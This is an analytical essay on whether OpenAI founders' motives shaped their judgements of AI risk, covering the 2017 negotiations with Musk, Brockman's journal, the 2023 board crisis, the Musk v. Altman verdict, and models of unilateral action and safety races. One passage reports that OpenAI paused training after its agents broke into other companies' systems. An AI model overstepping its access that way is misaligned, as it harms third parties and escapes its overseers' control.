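On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that Musk had said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. He had also said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator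 if he chose to.

They asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they wrote, and asked how it connected to his political goals. They also praised him for holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to let it go.

Finally, they acknowledged that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years "drive" their decisions, and had not pressed the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

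This is the clearest example of a corrupting motive in the OpenAI papers. Sutskever and Brockman wanted the money, failed to ask a question that their duties required, and admitted it while they still had something to lose. The admission may have been partly tactical, because a rebuke is easier to accept from people who include themselves in it. They also said they kept quiet partly because they feared losing their partners. Neither point makes the admission false, and people rarely invent a discreditable motive when they already have a more sympathetic one.

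They noticed the mistake themselves the day before they wrote, as they were about to make a final commitment. They had skipped a question, and having to sign something reminded them of it. A director who has underestimated a risk, by contrast, can keep rechecking her arithmetic without finding the error. The influence of a motive may therefore be easier to notice when it makes people overlook an issue than when it biases an estimate.

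Altman, who later wrote of a "ring of power", is harder to judge. By his co-founders' account, he had defended the principle that no one person should control AGI. He also wanted to be chief executive, and defending the principle helped keep Musk out of the job.

Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived. He wrote that he had had enough, and that unless the others made a firm commitment to stay, he would be "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for their start-up. In the same minute, Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

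### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained and quoted in court. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes some of the surrounding text. The most disputed passages date from November 2017, after the negotiations had failed. OpenAI says that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever for proof that they were committed to the non-profit. He wanted two extra board seats and promises that they would stay for a while and not poach staff.

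In one passage, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He then drafted what they should tell Musk instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. In context, he seems to have been working out how to avoid making a false promise, although the first lines alone can look like a plan to deceive.

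Other lines are still awkward for OpenAI in context. Brockman wrote of Musk, "The true answer is that we want him out." He thought that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk could "correctly" complain that they "weren't honest with him" about their plans. He added that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was weighing terms he and Sutskever never accepted, that Musk and his staff knew the two men preferred a for-profit, and that nobody lied.

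The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled in January 2026 that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). She gave this as a reason to let a jury hear the case and did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone.

In another entry from 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that he had been choosing between accepting Musk's terms and starting again without him, and that with a billion dollars he would feel "good" and stop caring which happened. By the time he testified, his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the non-profit. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built the company's value with "blood, sweat and tears" and had created the best-resourced non-profit in history. The judge said Brockman "hasn't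 really answered the question", according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*.

The journal shows that Brockman thought about becoming rich while he was deciding what OpenAI should be, which is a conflict of interest in Dennis Thompson's sense. Money changed his decision only if he would have decided differently without the prospect of it, and the notes contain evidence on both sides. He and Sutskever concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp" before they knew what donors would give. Yet they had believed since the summer that they needed billions, and OpenAI's extracts also record that Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to push Musk out and that they should try to make the non-profit work.

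They did try for a while. Musk resigned in February 2018, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. Whether this was the act that Brockman had called morally bankrupt depends on what Musk had agreed to by then. OpenAI says that when Musk left, he told its staff to pursue the path they saw to billions of dollars. When OpenAI sent him an advance copy of the announcement, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new arm.

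### Whether OpenAI had to take investors' money

The need for capital is the best alternative explanation for the change of structure. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers wanted a return and were not willing to donate billions. Musk wrote in December 2018 that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". A founder with no interest in wealth could easily have reached the same conclusion.

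Some donors might have given more if OpenAI had stayed a non-profit. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Zilis reported that Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board and ran the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by the move to a for-profit. He had potentially offered a larger gift on the condition that OpenAI stay a non-profit, though he had not firmly committed, and Altman had mentioned a figure of $100 million. Brockman wrote in his notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. A $100 million gift would have covered two-thirds of that, but only 1% of the $10 billion that the founders expected to need eventually. So OpenAI could perhaps have delayed the decision to become a for-profit by a year, but probably could not have avoided it.

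OpenAI could not have avoided taking on investors while it kept the same goal. A laboratory that studied how AI systems fail, or advised governments about them, could have run on donations. OpenAI needed billions because its leaders had decided to build AGI and wanted to be ahead of Google. The need for capital explains why they took on investors, even if they were not greedy, but that need came from the desire this report examines.

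The founders' answer to this was that people without the most advanced systems would have little say in how the technology turned out, and their January 2018 plans included advising governments as well as building data centres. Their argument is reasonable, but a person who longed to build the machine would welcome it, and nothing in these papers shows anyone trying hard to refute it.

### The email about rivals

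In an email of 1 October 2022, Altman proposed releasing a small language model, partly to discourage competitors and their investors. The rival he had in mind was Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion (Willison, 2026), and the email had nothing to do with Musk.

The motive is plain here because Altman stated it. He could have made a safety argument, that fewer well-funded rivals might mean fewer careless ones, but he did not make it in that passage. It is harder to show that the motive changed anyone's judgement. A model of GPT-3's ability was two years behind the frontier, and a careful person might have thought it harmless to release. OpenAI was also still debating open source in February 2025, when Altman wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the issue.

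In February 2023 Forbes reported, in a passage quoted on Willison's site, that OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised tools. It returned to ChatGPT in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and as products like Stable Diffusion set off a boom. Competition appears to have helped change what OpenAI launched and when. But Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored" of the chatbot, so the staff may have thought they were releasing something minor. This looks like ordinary commercial pressure, and there is no sign that it changed anyone's estimate of a danger.

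### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being consistently candid with it. Five days later he was set to return, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board. Toner testified in 2026 that the dismissal had no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026).

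Sutskever, also a director, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he felt that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

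The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. When lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, he said that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him explaining that he had "fully believed" what she told him. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, on the strength of something Murati said another executive had told her, and he never asked that executive. (Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.)

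One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on sending GPT-4 Turbo through an internal safety review. Of the allegations the lawyers raised, this one comes closest to a judgement about risk. But Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman was for or against it. He told the lawyers he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati testified at the trial that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Altman replied "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy.

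Even if everything in the memo were true, it would mostly be evidence of dishonesty. Dishonesty matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a developer's word, but it doesn't show that the desire to build a maximally intelligent machine has distorted anyone's judgement.

Sutskever's change of mind is better evidence of that. He had thought Altman should be dismissed, but within days he signed a letter calling for his return. He testified that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason had nothing to do with whether Altman was honest or fit to lead. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that letting it be destroyed would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner saying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would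 be right, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

Sutskever's attachment to something he had spent eight years building could explain that answer. A sober calculation could also explain it, because most of the staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, where OpenAI's non-profit board would have had no authority over their work. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his shares, though on his lawyer's instructions he would not say what he thought they were worth. He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

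The people who tried to remove Altman also had possible conflicts of interest. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had at one point supported removing her from the board. OpenAI's lawyer pointed to her past association with Open Philanthropy and to Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that Toner's complaints about Altman were wrong, and almost everyone involved would have to be disbelieved if a conflict of interest were proof of bad faith.

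OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode, and in March 2024 the company published a summary but not a full report. The lawyers found that trust had broken down between Altman and the earlier board. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision to remove him. There is reason for caution, because the directors who commissioned the review had replaced the ones whose decision it examined. Still, its main finding is compatible with the testimony of Toner, who also described a loss of trust rather than a dispute about a particular danger.

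### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken with more than a hundred people connected to Altman and repeatedly with Altman himself. They had also seen memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but they wrote the memos before they ran those companies.

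The reporters found no single decisive document. In WNYC Studios' interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said most of their sources had come to feel they could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Colleagues remembered him claiming to be a table tennis champion and then playing badly. Altman said it was probably a joke. More seriously, people told the reporters that OpenAI's leaders had once considered offering AGI to competing governments, including China and Russia, and that some staff had threatened to resign over it. OpenAI said this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time and that nothing came of it.

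A hundred sources are weaker evidence if many of them are repeating one another. Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life, which his rivals were promoting and people in the industry had told them were common knowledge. They found nothing to support the claims, which shows that a widely shared belief in Silicon Valley is little evidence of the truth. The complaints about his candour are better supported, by documents and first-hand accounts.

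Marantz's strongest example is the change in how Altman describes the dangers of AI. Altman recruited OpenAI's first researchers by telling them he was as frightened of AI as they were. He once wrote that a machine could destroy humanity without meaning to, simply because its goals differed from ours. More recently, Marantz said, Altman has applied the word "alignment" (making AI do what people want) to annoyances such as social media feeds that waste users' time. Marantz concluded, "either you were lying then or you're lying now".

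Altman may instead have learned something reassuring from years of building these systems, though Marantz said Altman did not give that explanation. Or his beliefs may have drifted towards what his company needed, without his ever saying anything he thought untrue. Altman himself said he had adapted to changing circumstances. Farrow conceded that this was not totally unfair, but thought it could not explain everything.

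Farrow came away thinking Altman was not a villain. Altman told him about a long habit of pleasing people and avoiding conflict, and Farrow thought that he "often believes what he is saying in the moment". If so, Altman is closer to a motivated reasoner than to a liar. But his motive would be a wish for other people's agreement, and he could have had that wish in any business. It would make him unreliable about AI for reasons that have little to do with a desire to build a superintelligence.

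### What the court decided

A federal jury in Oakland heard three weeks of testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He told jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman and OpenAI answered that they had never promised to keep the organization a non-profit forever, and that Musk was suing because he could not have unilateral control.

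On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) noted. For his claims to be timely, any harm to Musk had to occur after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim.

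So no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed a charitable purpose. In March 2025, the judge called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Neither the verdict for OpenAI nor the evidence against it settles whether its founders kept to that purpose.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The appeal that made news in July was xAI's, in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* still described Musk's own appeal as something he had vowed to do.

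The trial would have produced little evidence about attitudes to risk in any case. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, because "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

### Naming the danger in advance

OpenAI's founders can't claim ignorance of the risks, because they wrote warnings about them. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He said that to keep it, they should try their best to remain a non-profit and refuse to destroy the world in a race, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Fourteen months later OpenAI announced its for-profit arm.

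The warnings did have some effect. Fear of an AGI dictatorship helped stop the founders from handing Musk control when they badly wanted his money. The 2019 structure capped investors' returns, and Altman later told Musk that it let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Founders who had never worried about these risks would probably have built fewer safeguards.

But they found it easier to see the danger in others. Musk saw it in Hassabis, Sutskever and Brockman saw it in Musk, and Sutskever later saw it in Altman. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein found a similar pattern in bargainers who, after learning about bias, expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The email of 20 September 2017 is the exception, and it came only after weeks of negotiation.

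Brockman also wrote, in the letter in which he warned about a race, that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Six months earlier, Sutskever had promised to completely solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of August 2017. In January 2025, when OpenAI introduced a web-browsing agent, it still called robustness to such attacks "an open research problem."

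These forecasts are the closest match in the papers to the director's misreading of a 2% risk as 0.8%. A builder who expects to solve safety in three years has little reason to slow down. But Sutskever was just as wrong when no danger was involved. In July 2017 he predicted that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years. Both men were also writing to the person they hoped would pay for the work. So general optimism and salesmanship could explain the errors, and either would have misled anyone who relied on the forecasts.

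Sutskever offered a bleaker explanation at his deposition. He expected that, with very few exceptions, whoever ends up in charge of AGI will be very good at power, and that choosing between such people will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for someone others would call a saint to get there. If he is right, the founders' warnings were never likely to be enough, because people win control of a company like OpenAI by being good at power, whether or not they heed such warnings.

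## How one developer's optimism becomes everyone's risk

Sutskever's forecast about who ends up in charge of AGI is a claim about selection, which may favour optimists as well as people who are good at gaining power. A company can underestimate the danger of its own machine without anyone there misreading a test result, if the people who saw more danger went to work elsewhere. If several companies can each act alone, the most optimistic one may decide for all of them.

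### Who joins and who stays

Suppose a project would do 1 unit of net harm to the public. Researchers who study it make honest mistakes, so their estimates of its value follow a bell curve centered on −1, with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of them will think the project worth doing. If only those people apply to work on it, the company's staff will wrongly value it at about +0.5 on average, even though the average estimate across the whole field was correct.

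Selection for optimism continues after hiring. People who come to think the danger is too great tend to leave, so those who remain are more optimistic on average. Promotion may have a similar effect, because a manager can more easily show the revenue from launching a product than the accident that delaying it may have prevented.

Surveys support part of this story. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate poll. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime most often as harms. They disagreed much more about benefits, with fewer than 1% of researchers thinking AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The field seems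 to attract people who find the goal exciting, but it is less clear that it attracts people who think the dangers are small.

Comparisons between employers are also mixed. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much. Yet Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that the figure was much the same in companies and universities. This is mild evidence against the idea that worried people stay in universities. The evidence is weak because someone can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something else, and because over three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

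Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks. On a five-point scale of agreement, those in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The industry group had only about 18 people, so the difference between it and the academics could easily be due to chance.

Some people also join because they are worried. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) lists four Anthropic leaders, including Amodei, who signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviews researchers at the leading developers off the record. In June 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody was "not an uncommon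 belief" among them. Most of those who gave her a reason for carrying on said that success would end disease and poverty. They think these benefits justify a risk they take seriously.

The following month more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives the count as 1,324 and names Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask for those tools to be used.

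Critics select themselves too. The typical attendee at a Harvard event on AI risk arrived believing that AI had about a 50% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of that gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are no more representative than people who apply to build AGI.

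Whether worried employees balance the optimists depends on who decides. A hundred anxious researchers won't affect a launch if the executives who approve it don't share their anxiety. Departures are hard to interpret because they rarely reveal how the leavers' estimates compared with those of the people who stayed. They can also unintentionally add to the risk. Amodei and Sutskever both left OpenAI and started their own AI companies. Whatever their reasons, each added a team that can act without the others' consent.

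### The most optimistic team decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the planet cools. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic tends to take it, even if most judge it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

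If each of *N* teams independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one team takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose five teams independently estimate the value of a step whose true value is −1. Their errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and each team acts if its estimate is above zero. Each team has a 16% chance of acting. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so at least one team takes the step 58% of the time.

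Bostrom and colleagues stress that no team in this model is selfish or biased. If one team wants the step to be good and so overestimates its value by 1 on average, that team will act half the time, and the chance that at least one team acts rises to 75%. If all five teams have that bias, the chance is 97%. The last column below gives the chance that the step would happen if the teams decided by majority vote.

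| Teams' estimates | Any team can act alone | Majority of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| None biased | 58% | 3% |
| One runs 1 too high | 75% | 7% |
| All five run 1 too high | 97% | 50% |

Removing the one biased team's bias reduces the risk only from 75% to 58%, while a vote among the teams reduces it to 7% even if that team stays biased. So critics who focus on the character of the most reckless founder may be addressing the smaller part of the problem. But a vote gives much less protection when the teams share a bias, as companies that recruit from the same pool of enthusiasts probably do.

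Scientists have occasionally made such decisions together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

A team could also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what it would believe if every other team had considered the same step and declined to take it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if steps are as likely to be good as bad and estimates are as noisy as in the example, each of four teams should act only when its estimate exceeds 1. If the five teams here adopted that threshold, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to 11%. With one biased team it would be 23%, because that team would apply the same threshold to an estimate already distorted by its bias.

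AI development departs from the model in several ways. Developers want revenue and credit as well as the common good, which makes matters worse. Their errors aren't independent, since their researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and move between companies. If the five teams made identical errors, they would act 16% of the time, as often as one team alone, but a vote among them wouldn't prevent the mistake. Many of the developers' steps are reversible because they can withdraw a product that goes wrong, but they can't recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. In the model, a step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas people who justify building AI by pointing to less careful rivals must believe that its value depends on who takes it.

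The number of teams is uncertain as well. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few could afford to train a leading model, so the number of teams in a position to take the riskiest steps is probably closer to five than to 72.

An optimistic developer that can launch a system alone may also be able to block a pause. If a pause works only when everyone joins, a single refusal can make it fail, much as one permanent member can veto a resolution in the UN Security Council.

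Deferring to the group has drawbacks. Under that rule, Daniel Ellsberg apparently should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may mostly remember the mavericks whose actions turned out well, and that the group need not consist only of people able to act. The second reply matters more for AI, because the companies that can train a leading model are the ones that decided long ago that it was worth doing. Anyone who judged otherwise never bought the computers, and so would have no vote in a group limited to those able to act.

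### Cutting corners to win

The unilateralist's curse can occur without rivalry between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) describes the opposite case, a race in which every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are and takes the risk to win.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's machine works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team is equally happy for a rival to win, and at *e* = 1 it considers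 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ* per unit of safety given up, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds one unit of risk per unit of safety given up in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

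The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own, or everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Its own only | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger throughout this table. (Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.) Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by skimping on safety, and a leader who sees a rival close behind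 has to skimp to stay ahead.

The model represents a builder's motives as enmity, which is how much she would mind a rival building the machine instead. A researcher who would be just as glad to see a rival build it has an enmity of zero and takes every precaution. A founder who wants the credit has high enmity, and so does a founder with no ambition who sincerely believes that her rivals would be tyrants, so both skip the same precautions.

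These percentages describe an imaginary contest and are not forecasts. The model has a single finishing line, no regulators, and no customers who prefer a safe product. Real developers don't always act as if any delay would lose them the race. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its model training after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

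### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Sun heard a version of this from many researchers, which she summarised as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." A worried person at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without Anthropic, so that it is better to take part and make a safer product. For the argument to be sound, four things have to be true:

1. Someone else would build the machine anyway, and about as soon.
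2. They would do it more dangerously, or use it worse.
3. Taking part doesn't make everyone hurry by enough to cancel the benefit.
4. Nothing else the person could do, such as campaigning for limits, would help more.

A careful developer who enters the race to reduce the risk can easily fail, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a careless rival has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful developer has a 2% chance. If she enters and wins half the time, the overall risk falls from 4% to 3%. But if the competition leads both to cut corners and adds a percentage point to each one's risk, the total is back at 4%. Or suppose the rival, left alone, had only a 75% chance of ever finishing. Then the risk without her was already 3%, and her entry doesn't reduce it.

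Founders have disagreed about who would be worse. Altman named Google in 2015, and Musk named Hassabis. More recent warnings have been about foreign governments. Willison quotes Amodei warning in July 2026 that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US", though he was arguing for a crackdown on copying, not explaining why Anthropic builds. Rendall and colleagues report that in August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". These men could all be right that a dictatorship would be worse than any of them, but they can't each be right that the others are worse.

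Defenders have a good case on the first condition. Several rich companies are already building the technology, and if one of them closed, the others would hire its staff. On the second, Sun points out that Anthropic won't sell to Chinese companies, although it would profit from doing so, and she attributes this to Amodei's personal beliefs. An outside critic couldn't make that choice because they have nothing to sell. 1,324 insiders asking for a way to slow down may also influence Washington more than the same number of professors would.

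The most ambitious defence of racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead partly because it could then "cash in" some of its advantage by spending extra time on safety. The race model partly supports him. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a bigger lead means more caution. But the teams in that model get their leads by luck, whereas a country that has to race for its lead may give up caution to get it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the winner would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned, and they note that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

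They also doubt the first condition, at least for China, which they think does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. But a Chinese company could build the machine even if its government had not decided to race. Even people who take the rivalry seriously may think the risk is too high. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security leaders, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership.

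It is unusually hard to tell whether this argument is an honest reason or a rationalisation, because it recommends what an ambitious person already wanted to do and depends on what would have happened without her, which nobody can observe. It can also be self-fulfilling. If American companies race because they expect China to, China may decide that it has to race, and the companies' original fear will then seem justified. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers thought AGI was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than those who doubted it to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

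A developer who builds only because others will should welcome an enforceable agreement that stops everyone, including itself. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" is some evidence of that attitude, but signing requires little sacrifice while no such agreement exists.

Top researchers also can't plausibly claim that the machine would arrive just as soon without them. Sun says that developers pay packages of $100 million to poach people from one another, because so few can do the work. Companies would hardly pay that for someone they could easily replace. A junior engineer can make the claim more plausibly, but if she has too little influence to affect the pace of the work, she probably won't make it much safer either.

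Joseph Rotblat is the best example of someone who sincerely acted on the argument. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit that decision with setting off the British bomb project. He later left Los Alamos, which suggests that his reason was sincere, but by then the work could go on without him.

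## What a developer's assurances are worth

Readers can assess Rotblat's argument for starting work on a bomb before Germany did without knowing anything about him. But to assess his report of what General Groves said about the bomb's purpose, they have to consider how good his memory was and whether he had a reason to invent the remark. AI developers also offer both arguments and testimony, often in the same document, and a suspect motive is a far stronger reason to doubt their testimony than their arguments.

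### Arguments and testimony

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If Altman argues that competition between companies stops any one of them from controlling AI, he profits when people believe him, but that doesn't make his argument weaker. It is the same mistake to accept an argument about extinction because the person making it gave up a well-paid job.

Knowing a developer's motive can still help readers check his argument. People who want a conclusion tend to collect evidence for it, so it makes sense to look for what the developer left out. If readers find nothing missing, his motive alone is no reason to reject the argument.

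Testimony is different because accepting it means taking the speaker's word. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume listed reasons to suspect witnesses, and one was that they "have an interest in what they affirm". When people rely on a witness, the witness's reliability is part of their evidence, so Hume was not committing the genetic fallacy.

Most people who hear a developer say "Our tests show this model is safe" are relying on the developer's word, even though the claim is phrased as a scientific conclusion. Outsiders can't repeat tests on a model the company hasn't released. They usually don't know which tests the company ran and then dropped, or how many times it repeated a test the model failed at first.

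Suppose outsiders initially think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A tester with no stake in the result reports danger for 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A tester who badly wants the model to be safe reports danger for only 20% of dangerous models and 0.5% of safe ones.

| Who ran the test | Chance of danger after "it's safe" | Chance of danger after "it's dangerous" |
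|---|---|---|
| Tester with no stake | 2.3% | 64% |
| Tester who wants it to be safe | 8.2% | 82% |
| Tester who would call any model safe | 10% | Never reports this |

The eager tester's assurance is worth little, since it lowers the figure only from 10% to 8.2%. Even an assurance from a tester who would call anything safe just leaves the figure at 10%. A suspect motive is therefore a reason to give an assurance less weight, not to believe the opposite. The eager tester's warnings deserve more belief than the neutral tester's, because she so rarely raises a false alarm.

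### Critics have motives too

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students at Boston University, argue that incentives mislead AI's critics as well as its builders. Writers, artists and professors stand to lose income and status to the technology, so they have a reason to accept weak arguments against it. Kumar and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. They add that rejecting the critics' arguments because of these incentives would be the genetic fallacy, and then examine the arguments one at a time.

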